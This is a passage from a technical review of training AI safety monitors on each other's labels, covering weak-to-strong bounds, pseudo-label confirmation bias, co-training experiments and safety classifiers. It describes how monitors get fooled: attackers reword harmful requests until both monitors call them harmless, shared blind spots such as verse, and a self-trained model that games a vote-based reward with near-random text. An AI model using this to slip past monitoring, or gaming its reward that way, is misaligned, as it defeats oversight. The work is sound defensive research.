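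This works only if the teacher's mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours, and expansion measures the extent to which they do. Take the examples of one true class, such as harmful exchanges. Let *G* be those that the teacher labels correctly and *B* those that it labels wrongly. The data expand with constant *c* if, for any group that makes up a share *p* of *G* larger than some threshold *q*, the group's neighbours make up a share of *B* larger than *c* times *p*. If *c* is 0.8 and *q* is below one half, the neighbours of any half of *G* make up more than 40% of *B*.

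A student that is right and robust on 95% of *G* must then also be right on at least 76% of *B*. The condition only has to hold for groups that some version of the student could get right, so it is much easier to meet than a condition on every possible group.

### Two bounds on the student's error

The bound for pseudolabel correction applies to one true class at a time. Let *α* be the teacher's error rate in that class, *d* the share of examples on which the trained student disagrees with the teacher's labels, and *ρ* the share at which the student is not robust. If *α* is below one half and *d*, *ρ* and *q* are not too large, the student's error rate is at most

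*d* + *α*(1 − 3*c*/2) + 2*αρ*/(1 − 2*α*).

Without expansion, the first two terms would add up to *d* + *α*, because the student could be wrong wherever the teacher is wrong and also wherever the two disagree. Expansion lowers this total. A student that was always right would have *d* = *α*, so the bound can show that it beats its teacher only if *c* is above two-thirds.

The last term penalizes lack of robustness. A student that copied every label would have *d* = 0, but if *c* were high, it would have to label many examples differently from their neighbours, so *ρ* would be large.

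The bound for coverage expansion applies to examples that the teacher left unlabelled. It assumes that these examples expand both to *G* and to *B*. With *ρ* now measured on the unlabelled examples and *d* still measured on the labelled ones, the student's error rate on the unlabelled examples is at most

*ρ*(1 + *α*/(1 − 2*α*)) + max[*q*, (*d* − *cα*)/(*c*(1 − 2*α*))].

If a robust student gets an unlabelled example wrong, it also gets the correctly labelled neighbours wrong, so it disagrees with the teacher on them. But a student that gets unlabelled examples right will also disagree with the teacher, because it corrects the teacher's mistakes on neighbouring examples. The formula subtracts *cα* to allow for this second kind of disagreement.

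Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of the examples it labels, the student disagrees with 12% of its labels, the student is perfectly robust and *q* is very small. The bound is about 4% if *c* is 0.9, but 17.5% if *c* is 0.5. The bound never falls below *q*, because groups of mistakes smaller than *q* may have too few labelled neighbours to expose them.

Blum and Mitchell's result for independent views is the special case with *c* = 1, *q* = 0 and *ρ* = 0.

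### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews from IMDb. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise left it unlabelled. The rule covered only 6% of reviews. The student was a linear classifier whose inputs were sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. It was therefore similar in form to a probe.

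To measure expansion, the researchers had language models paraphrase reviews. For example, they turned a negative review containing "incredible", which the rule had mislabelled, into one containing "horrible", which the rule would label correctly. They trained the student five times and reported the worst error rates:

| Reviews | Teacher's error | Student's error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the teacher | 11% | 4% | 5% |
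| Positive, labelled by the teacher | 33% | 35% | 37% |
| Negative, unlabelled | no labels | 16% | 37% |
| Positive, unlabelled | no labels | 29% | 33% |

As the theory predicted, the student clearly corrected its teacher on labelled negative reviews but not on labelled positive ones. Measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews, where the student disagreed with 12% of the teacher's labels, and 0.50 for the positive reviews, where it disagreed with 29%. Over the five runs, the student averaged about two percentage points better than its teacher on the positive reviews, but this difference was well within the variation between runs.

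The bounds in the table come from tighter versions of the theorems. For labelled reviews, the formula is

[*d* − *α*(2*c*′ − 1)] / (1 − 2*c*′*α*), where *c*′ = *c*/(1 − *α* + *cα*).

For the negative reviews this gives 5%, while the simpler bound gives 9%. For the positive reviews both give 37%.

All four printed bounds leave out the penalty for lack of robustness, so they are estimates rather than guarantees. For labelled negative reviews the omission may not matter much, because the full bound would stay below the teacher's 11% unless the student was non-robust at about a quarter of them. But for unlabelled negative reviews, each percentage point of non-robust reviews would add three or four points to the bound, so a few per cent would bring it up to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The expansion figures may also be too high, because they are the lowest values from only five trained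 students, and training could produce other students with lower values.

A student that only counted words reproduced the teacher's labels exactly and called every unlabelled review negative, for an overall accuracy of 50%. The student with sentence embeddings reached 82%, compared with 89% when it trained on correct labels. Both students were linear classifiers, so using a simple student does not prevent copying if its features make the teacher's rule easy to express.

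*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) reports a similar measurement for a model that outlines cell nuclei in brain images. The bound there was 32%, and the student's error was 17%, below the error rate of its training labels.

### Why one corrected class may not be enough

A student monitor can make fewer mistakes than its teacher and still miss more harmful exchanges, depending on which class it corrects. Suppose that "negative" in the film test meant harmless and "positive" meant harmful. On 1,000 labelled examples of each class, the teacher would make 440 mistakes and the student 390, with the whole improvement coming from fewer false alarms. The number of harmful exchanges missed would rise from 330 to 350.

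If the classes were swapped, misses would fall from 110 to 40 and false alarms would rise slightly. A developer therefore has to measure correction separately for harmful and harmless exchanges, and preferably for each kind of harm, because expansion can also differ between kinds of harm.

### What the theory implies for monitors

A student that was already better than its teacher can also get worse during training and still beat the teacher. In the running example, the cheap monitor C is wrong on 20% of each class and the expensive monitor E on 10%. Suppose E trains on C's labels, is perfectly robust and ends up disagreeing with 20% of the labels. The tighter bound guarantees that E is better than C if *c* is above 0.57, but it guarantees that E is better than it was before training only if *c* is above 0.8. C can improve much more easily by training on E's labels, because it would improve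 even if it copied E exactly.

According to the theory, a student is most likely to correct its teacher's mistakes when they are scattered. If C misses one request because of an odd phrase but flags most paraphrases of that request, E cannot easily learn the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong.

Neighbouring examples do not help E correct a systematic blind spot, such as the earlier example of harmful requests in verse. A harmful poem's closest neighbours are other harmful poems, which C has also labelled harmless. Prose versions of the same requests have correct labels, but E need not classify the two forms the same way, so those labels do not reveal the mistake.

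A new kind of harm may have no labelled neighbours. If the examples closest to it are harmless, they provide no correction either, because the theory counts only neighbours with the same true label. The group of examples showing the new harm may also be smaller than *q*, and then the bound holds even if the student gets them all wrong.

The bounds describe an average over a fixed distribution of examples, so they may not hold for examples an attacker chooses. If *α* is 10%, being non-robust at 1% of examples adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the bound on a student's error. But an attacker who finds mistakes among that 1% can send only those examples, and the monitor's error rate on that attacker's traffic could be 100%.

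Lang and colleagues also prove versions of their bounds for students that are robust only on average. These versions are more realistic, but they allow every example to have some neighbours that fool the student. A monitor could therefore meet all the conditions even if every harmful request had a rewording that got past it.

### Which errors a student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, later described the same mechanism in terms of what the student can represent. They analyse students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, which includes a probe trained with a squared-error loss but not a fine-tuned language model. In the simplest case, the student copies the part of the teacher's error that its own features can express and removes the rest. It beats the teacher if the error it removes is larger than the part of the truth that it cannot express.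 In one example, teachers with the same average error produce students with errors of 3 and 6.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar result for linear regression. The teacher's error passes to the student in full along the directions the student learns, while training suppresses error in the remaining directions.

How much a student can improve on its teacher varies widely. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) gives conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's in two-layer networks with random features. Under those conditions, cutting the teacher's error tenfold would cut the student's about a hundredfold. The paper also gives conditions under which the student does not improve on its teacher at all.

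Whether a student corrects its teacher can depend as much on the examples the teacher labels as on the models. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) give the example of photographs that usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts. A weak teacher may rely on the background and mislabel the minority of animals in unusual places. In their regression model, a student trained on enough of the teacher's labels always beats the teacher if this minority is equally common in the teacher's training data and in the data the teacher labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve on the teacher even with unlimited labels.

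For monitors, the minority could be harmless inputs that look like attacks. These inputs are common in training pools but rare in live traffic, so there is a mismatch when a teacher learns from the pool and then labels live traffic.

A student can also pick up errors more easily if it already makes them occasionally. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answers and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. In one set of experiments in *ErrOPD* (2026), every student that already made a particular error in at least 0.11% of its answers reached at least half the teacher's error rate within 42 training steps. A student that started without the error did not acquire it. The threshold differed between pairs of models. The models generated text rather than classifying it, so the result is most relevant to expensive monitors that write out their reasoning before giving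 a verdict.

### Correction first, copying later

The amount of training also matters. Burns and colleagues found that when the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding the peak required correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels gave only about a third of that benefit.

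Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small image networks. When data was plentiful, the student corrected the teacher's labels early in training, but too much training could later make the student worse. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) suggests one reason. In its model, the student has learned difficult general skills in pretraining, and the teacher adds easier skills specific to the task. Too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the difficult skills.

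One remedy is to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when the teacher disagrees. In Burns's group's experiments on language tasks, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. But the method treated half of each batch as positive examples, which suits balanced data but not live traffic. Related confidence rewards gave poor results on highly imbalanced data. A reward for confidence could also strengthen any mistake the student already shares with its teacher.

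Another remedy is to discard labels the teacher is unsure about. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses Lang's bounds to argue that this helps by lowering *α*. *DC-W2S* (2026) extends the theory to labels weighted by their reliability, provided the weights are accurate. In practice the benefit may be small. Burns's group found that keeping only the teacher's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but no longer helped once 70–80% were. Neither discarding nor weighting labels removes mistakes the teacher makes with confidence.

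### Limits that more pseudo-labels cannot remove

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, are more pessimistic than Lang's group. They model a language model as a mixture of hidden concepts, each of which produces its own kind of answer. Adapting the model to a new task requires changing how much weight each concept gets. The weak teacher's labels provide information about the right weights but are biased, and the researchers prove that a student trained on them keeps some error however much data it receives. Having the strong model rewrite the weak labels first does not solve the problem. An idealised statistical procedure would, but they say it may be impractical for real tasks.

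The two theories rest on different assumptions, but their conclusions are compatible. Lang's bounds can show that a student is better than its teacher, while Somerstep and colleagues' result concerns whether the student ever reaches the truth. A monitor could therefore correct many of its teacher's mistakes and still have permanent blind spots.

Without trusted labels, a developer also cannot tell whether training has helped. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical, but the true answers differ. Training on one teacher's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one case and raises it by 1 in the other. Any method without trusted labels will therefore get the direction of the change wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases.

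Li and Cai show that anchor labels can settle whether a student has improved on its teacher. A developer needs more of them to confirm a smaller gain. If the developer wants to choose between several teachers or combine their labels, the number of anchor labels needed depends on how many unresolved differences there are between the resulting students, not on how many features the student reads. A probe that reads thousands of activations but has only a few possible teachers could therefore need fairly few anchor labels. These would still have to include enough harmful exchanges to show whether the student had improved on those.

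## Experiments on models that train on their own or each other's labels

Researchers have tested pseudo-labels on images and text for more than two decades. In many experiments, accuracy rises for a few rounds and then stalls or falls, often while the model grows more confident. Much of this work concerns a single model that trains on its own labels, but it is also relevant to pairs of monitors. Two monitors that keep training each other come to agree, as Wang and Zhou argued, and then behave much like a single model.

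### How a mistake gets past a confidence filter

The usual safeguard against bad pseudo-labels is a confidence threshold. The model labels the unlabelled examples, the developer keeps only the labels whose confidence is above a level such as 95%, and the model trains on those before labelling everything again. But training changes the model's confidence as well as its labels.

Suppose a monitor gives a harmful exchange a 30% chance of being harmful:

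1. In the first round, the filter leaves this exchange out. But it lets through some similar harmful exchanges that the monitor is wrongly sure are harmless. Training on them cuts the odds of harm for the whole group to a third, so the score of the first exchange falls to 12.5%.
2. In the second round the same thing happens again, and the score falls to 4.5%.
3. The monitor is now more than 95% sure that the exchange is harmless. The exchange passes the filter and enters the training data with the wrong label. Training on it directly lowers its score to 1.6%, and it now helps to pull down the scores of other exchanges like it.

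Hard labels speed this up. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's log-odds is *p* − *q*, where *p* is the model's score and *q* is the label. If a model trains on its own soft label, *q* equals *p* and the gradient starts at zero. If the model's score is 0.3 and it trains on a hard label of 0, the gradient starts at 0.3.

*DMT* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) measured how well a classifier's confidence separates its right labels from its wrong ones. The researchers trained an image classifier on 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and had it label 1,000 more. It got 12.9% of them wrong. To bring the error rate below 3%, they had to discard the least confident 60% of the labels, though most of those were correct. Even the most confident fifth contained some mistakes.

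### A network that trains on its own labels

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied confirmation bias on the same photographs. They gave a 13-layer network 500 or 4,000 labelled images and more than 40,000 unlabelled ones. After ten passes through the labelled images, the network labelled the rest itself. It then trained on everything for 400 passes and updated its soft labels after each one. These are the error rates on held-out images:

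| Training method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels with no remedy | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labelled images in each batch of 100 | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both remedies | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With 500 labels and no remedy, pseudo-labelling may have made the network less accurate. A network trained on only the 500 labelled images had an error rate of 43.6%, although it was tested on a different test set and trained with stronger image distortions. With 4,000 labels, the corresponding error rate was 19.3%, so pseudo-labelling helped a lot.

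Mixup trains the network on blends of two images. A blend of 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 truck", which discourages confident predictions. The other remedy counters the large number of pseudo-labels. With 500 labelled images, a random batch of 100 contains only about one, so the network trains almost entirely on its own guesses. Arazo's group also tracked the network's confidence in its wrong answers, which rose sharply during training. Both remedies reduced it.

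Error was about the same with a minimum of 8 or 16 labelled images per batch but rose to 19.4% with 64, when the network kept seeing the same 500 images. A different network architecture with both remedies still had an error of 29.5% until the researchers added dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and more varied image distortions, which cut it to 10.9%.

This suggests that a monitor's developer should control how often anchor labels appear in training as well as how many there are. A few thousand anchor labels mixed at random into millions of pseudo-labels would have very little influence.

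### Language models that train on their own answers

Recent experiments with language models often replace the confidence score with a vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each maths problem 32 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded the model for giving it.

At first this worked almost as well as training on the correct answers. The model's accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on peaked at about double its starting level. On the largest training set, which had about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on correct answers kept improving. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Its answers then agreed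 almost perfectly, as the labels of two monitors would if both always answered "harmless".

Shafayat's group could avoid the collapse by stopping training early, but they needed a small set of correct answers to know when to stop. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model except one specialised in mathematics had problems during long training when a vote among 16 answers set the reward. When the reward was the model's own certainty, even the mathematics model collapsed after about 200 steps.

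Some newer methods try to intervene before a wrong majority takes hold. One, TTRL-Guard, looks for signs that correct answers are disappearing from the vote. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, these safeguards reduce confirmation bias, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

A model can also get worse while its overall accuracy barely changes. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had a small language model answer 3,000 trivia questions and trained it on its answers, five times over. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%. But its confidence, which the researchers had rescaled to match its accuracy at the start, ended 4.9 percentage points too high. On the 20% of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

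A change like this would matter in a cascade that forwards only uncertain exchanges, such as the one Kramár's group tested. As the probe grew more confident, it would forward fewer exchanges to the expensive monitor. Sumit and colleagues corrected the average level of confidence without labels by rescaling it until the model was as uncertain overall as it had been at the start. In general, though, rescaling cannot restore the reliability of the most confident answers.

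Much of the overconfidence came from training the model on each of its answers twice. When it trained on each answer only once, the overconfidence disappeared. Filtering the answers by confidence made the problem worse. Keeping the more confident half left the model 4.6 points overconfident, while keeping a random half left its confidence almost unchanged. Sumit and colleagues ran the filter only once, so they treat this result as a warning.

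Other recent experiments agree that long training between rounds of labelling is risky and that the gains come early:

- In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), models labelled speech for emotion and emphasis. With 50 passes through the data between rounds of labelling, the quality of the emphasis labels fell from an F1 score of about 0.45 to 0.24 in one setting. Ten passes gave the most consistent results.
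- A classifier of politicians' posts in *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) was at its best in the second round, with a confidence threshold of 94%. By then the filter had added just 192 pseudo-labelled posts to 3,467 labelled ones. Later rounds made the classifier slightly worse.
- In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small model that reads images and text voted on its own labels and lost accuracy from the start. The paper suggests that its seven votes were too alike to expose mistakes.

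### Early experiments with two learners

Researchers hoped that a second classifier would provide the outside check that a model training on its own labels lacks. Early work found that whether it did depended on how different the two classifiers' features were. *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (Nigam and Ghani, 2000) showed that when the features of text data split naturally into two independent sets, methods that used the split did better than methods that ignored it. When there was no natural split, an artificial one sometimes helped.

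*Limitations of co-training for natural language learning from large datasets* (Pierce and Cardie, 2001) tried co-training on a larger problem, marking simple noun phrases in text. Co-training closed 36% of the gap in error between the co-trained classifiers and classifiers trained on a fully labelled version of the data. After that, the growing number of mistakes in the pseudo-labels stopped further progress. The paper proposed having a person correct the labels as the classifiers produced them. *Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views* (Ng and Cardie, 2003) found that, on another language task with no natural split, a single classifier training on its own labels did better than co-training and was less sensitive to its settings.

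These results are old, and the classifiers were far simpler than today's monitors. But the results show that adding a second learner does not guarantee better labels.

### Using disagreement to find bad labels

Later methods use the second model mainly to judge labels. In Dynamic Mutual Training, the method that Feng's group proposed, model A labels an example and model B trains on that label with a weight that depends on B's own opinion. If *p* is the probability that B gives to A's label, the weight is

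*p*^*γ*,

with *γ* between 3 and 5 in the experiments. The weight is zero if B disagrees with the label and is more confident than A was.

Suppose C gives "harmless" a probability of 0.9 for a harmful exchange, and *γ* is 4. If E gives "harmless" a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, and the bad label has almost no effect on E. If E shares C's error and gives "harmless" a probability of 0.95, the weight is 0.81, and the bad label keeps most of its influence.

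The method also suppresses useful corrections. If C correctly labels an exchange harmful with 90% confidence, but E gives "harmful" a probability of 0.2, the weight is again 0.0016. E therefore learns almost nothing from C about the exchanges that E confidently misses, which are the ones it would have to learn about to widen the pair's coverage.

Feng and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on a task in which networks divide photographs into labelled regions. With about 210 labelled images, a network trained without pseudo-labels scored 56.3 on a measure of overlap with the correct regions. Adding pseudo-labels chosen by confidence raised the score to 62.3. A single network that used the new weights on its own earlier labels scored 66.5, and two networks that labelled images for each other scored 68.4.

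Most of the improvement over the confidence filter therefore came from the weights, and the second network added another two points. With more labelled images, the second network added less than one point. Each comparison used a single random choice of labelled images, so differences this small are uncertain. Replacing A's label with B's when B disagreed more confidently did no better than ignoring the label.

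### What agreement is worth in the running example

Developers can also use the simpler agreement filter described earlier. If *b* is the shared error and *d* the disagreement, the share of wrong labels among those it keeps is

*b* / (1 − *d*).

For E and C on the balanced pool, the filter works as follows:

| Shared error *b* | Share of pool kept | Wrong labels among those kept | E's errors removed |
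|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (independent errors) | 74% | 2.7% | 8 in 10 |
| 0.04 | 78% | 5.1% | 6 in 10 |
| 0.08 | 86% | 9.3% | 2 in 10 |
| 0.10 (complete overlap) | 90% | 11.1% | none |

At a shared error of 8%, the filter discards 14% of the pool. E's label was correct for 12 of those 14 percentage points, so the developer loses many correct labels to reduce the error rate from 10% to 9.3%. Above a shared error of 8.75%, E's labels have a lower error rate without the filter.

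On live traffic, agreement can improve the accuracy of flags, the most important labels, much more. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, E raises 3,897 flags, of which 900 (23%) are correct. If C's errors are independent of E's, the two agree on about 750 flags, and 96% of these are correct. But if C repeats all of E's false alarms, they agree on about 3,717 flags, and only 19% are correct. A developer could find out which case applies by having people check a few dozen of the agreed flags.

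Checking flags would not reveal the harmful exchanges that both monitors miss, and the filter keeps those as examples of harmless traffic.

### A large and a small language model that improved each other

In *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*, Lang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) paired a large prompted language model, either GPT-3 or T0, with DeBERTa, a much smaller model that they partly retrained. This setup is much more like a pair of monitors in which one needs far more compute than the other. Two of the researchers, Hunter Lang and David Sontag, later worked on the neighbourhood theory of weak-to-strong training.

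The large models stayed fixed. For GPT-3, the trained part was a small model that weighted and corrected its answers to four different prompts. For T0, it was a soft prompt, a block of about 41,000 numbers placed in front of the input. The two sides took turns labelling. Each trained at first on the half of the data that the other had labelled most reliably, and this share grew by ten percentage points a round for five rounds. Each round discarded the old pseudo-labels, so later rounds could correct earlier mistakes.

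The figures below are accuracies in per cent. In RTE and CB, the model judges whether one statement follows from another. In TREC it sorts questions by type, and in BoolQ it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Task and large model | Large model before | Large model after | Small model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, GPT-3 | 62.8 | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| CB, GPT-3 | 76.8 | 83.5 | 86.2 |
| TREC, GPT-3 | 77.2 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
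| RTE, T0 | 68.9 | 87.0 | 86.3 |
| CB, T0 | 58.9 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| BoolQ, T0 | 56.4 | 49.1 | 48.9 |

Both models read the same text, and the team calls their views "highly dependent". Blum and Mitchell's independence condition therefore does not hold, yet the large model improved in five cases out of six. This does not contradict their theorem, which makes independence a sufficient condition for co-training to work, not a necessary one. The results fit better with the later theories, which require only that the two classifiers make different enough mistakes. So a developer cannot rule out mutual training just because a probe's activations come from the text that the other monitor reads.

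The team's method of choosing labels probably helped too. For T0 and DeBERTa, they linked each example to its 20 nearest neighbours and preferred labels that matched the neighbours' labels. On RTE, T0 was 68.9% accurate at first, but the labels this method selected in the first round were 90% accurate. The method is close to the idea that correctly labelled neighbours expose a mistake, and both work less well when the neighbours are mislabelled too.

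The failure on BoolQ came from poor starting labels. Blum and Mitchell's proof requires that the error rates on the two classes add up to less than 1. After the first round of training, the sum for DeBERTa's selected labels was 0.93, and in the next round the sum for T0's labels reached 0.98, so they contained almost no information. On CB, T0 improved but stayed well below the 80.4% it reached with correct labels. DeBERTa's first selection was 98% accurate but contained only 112 examples, and the soft prompt overfitted to them. T0's next labels were much worse, and the two models ended up with nearly identical predictions.

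One way to stop such a slide is to keep some of the labels unchanged. In *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, Rahman and Caragea (2025) had Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter language model, label all the data once. They then trained two small classifiers on these labels. Each classifier set how much weight the other gave each label, based on how confident and steady its own predictions had been during training, but neither could change a label.

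On three tasks that involved rating reviews or sorting questions, the pair averaged an error rate of 33.0%, compared with 40.8% for ordinary co-training from a few human labels and 37.2% for two classifiers trained on all the labels with equal weight. A single classifier with similar weights reached 33.9%, so here too the second network contributed much less than the weighting. Across five tasks, the pair's error rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than Phi-3's own, but Phi-3 did better on film reviews.

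This setup corresponds to an expensive monitor whose labels train two cheap ones. The fixed labels keep the cheap monitors from drifting off together. But they are not fully anchor labels, because they come from the expensive monitor, which is never trained to correct its mistakes.

### Where the benchmarks differ from live traffic

Nearly all of these experiments used data in which every class was common, and several of the methods depend on that. Arazo's group added a penalty that pushed the network to use all ten classes equally often. The same penalty would push a monitor to label half of all traffic harmful. Lang's 2022 experiments assumed that each class made up at least 1% of the data, which is ten times the rate of harm in the running example. Rahman and Caragea did test imbalanced data, and their method still beat a rival, but their most common class was only ten times as frequent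 as the rarest.

Remedies that rely on trusted labels also work less well when harms are rare. If a developer puts 16 anchor labels in every batch, drawn at random from traffic in which one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful anchor would appear only about once in 62 batches. Early stopping has the same problem. A random validation set of 500 exchanges would contain no harmful ones 61% of the time, and the developer could not then use it to detect when the monitors had begun to miss more harmful exchanges. The developer can add harmful examples that the monitors have already flagged, but these leave out whatever both monitors miss.

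Finally, the photographs and reviews in a benchmark are fixed, whereas an attacker can keep rewording a harmful request until both monitors are confident that it is harmless. That request will pass both confidence and agreement filters, and Dynamic Mutual Training will give it nearly full weight. If 100 such requests get through in a million exchanges, overall accuracy falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point, far less than the differences between repeated runs in most of these experiments.

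## Experiments on safety classifiers trained with model-made labels

Few researchers have tested model-made labels on data that contains jailbreaks, as opposed to data such as photographs or film reviews. In those few experiments, classifiers trained on model-made labels did almost as well as those trained on the original labels when the test data resembled the training pool. On other test data they sometimes did worse.

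### Three classifiers on one network

In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) used WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts and responses. They gave a 180-million-parameter DeBERTa model either 200 or 2,000 labelled prompts, half of them harmful. They hid the labels on the rest of the 77,013 training prompts and compared three ways of using these unlabelled prompts.

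In FixMatch, the classifier labels a lightly altered copy of a prompt. If its confidence is above a threshold, it is trained to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. MarginMatch also checks the classifier's past predictions. It keeps a running average of how far the chosen label has been ahead of the alternative, and drops the label if that average is too small.

MultiMatch is the closest of the three to mutual training. Sirbu, Popovici and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMatch*, designed it for general text classification. It puts three small output layers, called heads, on one shared network. Two heads label examples for the third, and each head takes a turn as the student. The weight of a pseudo-label depends on how confident the two labelling heads have been about that example:

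- If both are confident and agree, the label gets a weight of 1.
- If only one is confident, the student trains on that head's label with a larger weight, because the example is harder and has more to teach.
- If neither is confident, or both are confident and disagree, the method leaves the example out for now.

The student's prediction does not affect the weight, so a confident head can correct a student that is confidently wrong. Dynamic Mutual Training largely prevents this kind of correction. But the heads share almost all their parameters, which makes them a poor substitute for a probe and a separate language model.

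Some of the altered copies came from backtranslation, which translates a prompt into another language and back. The others came from two small language models without safety training. These models replaced suspicious words with alternatives that kept the same intent, and they lightly paraphrased the rest of the prompt.

The researchers measured F1 on the harmful class, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful prompts the classifier catches). With 200 labels and rewritten copies, MultiMatch raised F1 on WildGuard's test prompts from 0.748 to 0.795. FixMatch and MarginMatch both reached 0.783, so most of the gain did not require three heads.

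FixMatch gained nothing from backtranslated copies of prompts, scoring 0.746. This fits the theory that similar examples expose a mistake, because backtranslation often changed a prompt too little to provide a useful neighbour or changed its meaning completely. For responses, however, backtranslation did better in every comparison with 200 labels. The researchers think the small rewriting models produced noisy copies of responses.

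With 2,000 labels, the scores for prompts were as follows:

| Training method | WildGuard | OpenAI moderation | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled prompts only | 0.828 | 0.659 | 0.769 |
| FixMatch, backtranslation | 0.846 | 0.628 | 0.749 |
| MarginMatch, backtranslation | 0.836 | 0.627 | 0.725 |
| MultiMatch, backtranslation | 0.840 | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| FixMatch, rewriting | 0.854 | 0.595 | 0.776 |
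| MarginMatch, rewriting | 0.855 | 0.579 | 0.762 |
| MultiMatch, rewriting | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.776 |

A classifier trained on all 77,013 labels scored 0.870 on WildGuard, so MultiMatch closed two-thirds of the gap to that score with 2,000 labels. Its lead over FixMatch had shrunk to 0.002. Each score is an average over three random choices of labelled prompts, reported without error bars, so a difference that small is little evidence that MultiMatch is better.

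Pseudo-labels can also make a classifier much less accurate when labels are very scarce. In a comparison that Sirbu and colleagues report, the pseudo-labeling method FixMatch misclassified 30.2% of news stories when given 40 labels, twice the error rate of a classifier trained on the 40 labels alone.

Even the original labels in WildGuardMix come largely from models. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used language models to write most of the training data and GPT-4 to check the labels. When people labelled a sample of 500 items, they agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for prompts and 82% of those for responses. The test set is more reliable because three people labelled every item. DeBERTa scored 0.870 when trained on all the GPT-4-checked labels, but human labels might have produced a better classifier.

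### Why the gains did not reach OpenAI's test set

On the public test set from OpenAI's moderation system, all six versions of pseudo-labelling with 2,000 labels scored 0.029 to 0.080 below plain training. The versions with rewritten copies scored lowest on this set, although they had scored highest on WildGuard. Going from 200 labels to 2,000 raised plain training's score on OpenAI's set from 0.531 to 0.659, but the score for MultiMatch with rewriting barely changed, from 0.589 to 0.585.

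Training on pseudo-labels may have narrowed the range of prompts the classifier handles well. All the unlabelled prompts came from the same pool as the labelled ones, so the classifier learned that pool's topics and phrasing closely, and it may have lost simpler rules that worked on other prompts. Dinută and colleagues also suspect the lack of variety in their unlabelled data, and add that a model as small as theirs may generalise poorly.

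An experiment by Rao and colleagues shows how much variety in training data can matter. They removed 1,888 prompts by real chatbot users from a training set of 86,759 items. The F1 score on their own test prompts fell only from 88.9 to 88.7 (out of 100), but it fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test set of real users' prompts.

Another possible, less worrying explanation for the drop on OpenAI's set is that the two datasets define harm differently. Markov and colleagues built OpenAI's system to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. WildGuard's four broad categories are privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 79.0 on OpenAI's set but only 12.1 on WildGuard's test prompts. A classifier that learned WildGuard's definition perfectly could therefore lose points on OpenAI's set.

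The classifier may also have become stricter about borderline prompts. The largest monitor in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* scored 68.8 on OpenAI's set when the Qwen team counted its "controversial" verdicts as harmful, and 81.3 when the team counted them as harmless. The stricter reading scored higher on WildGuard and Aegis 2.0. If training on rewritten copies made DeBERTa stricter, its scores should have risen on WildGuard, risen or held steady on Aegis 2.0, and fallen on OpenAI's set, which is roughly what happened. Backtranslation fits this explanation less well because it also lowered the scores on Aegis 2.0.

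Pseudo-labels could easily shift how permissive a classifier is, because they change the mix of examples it trains on. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples in training made a model more permissive.

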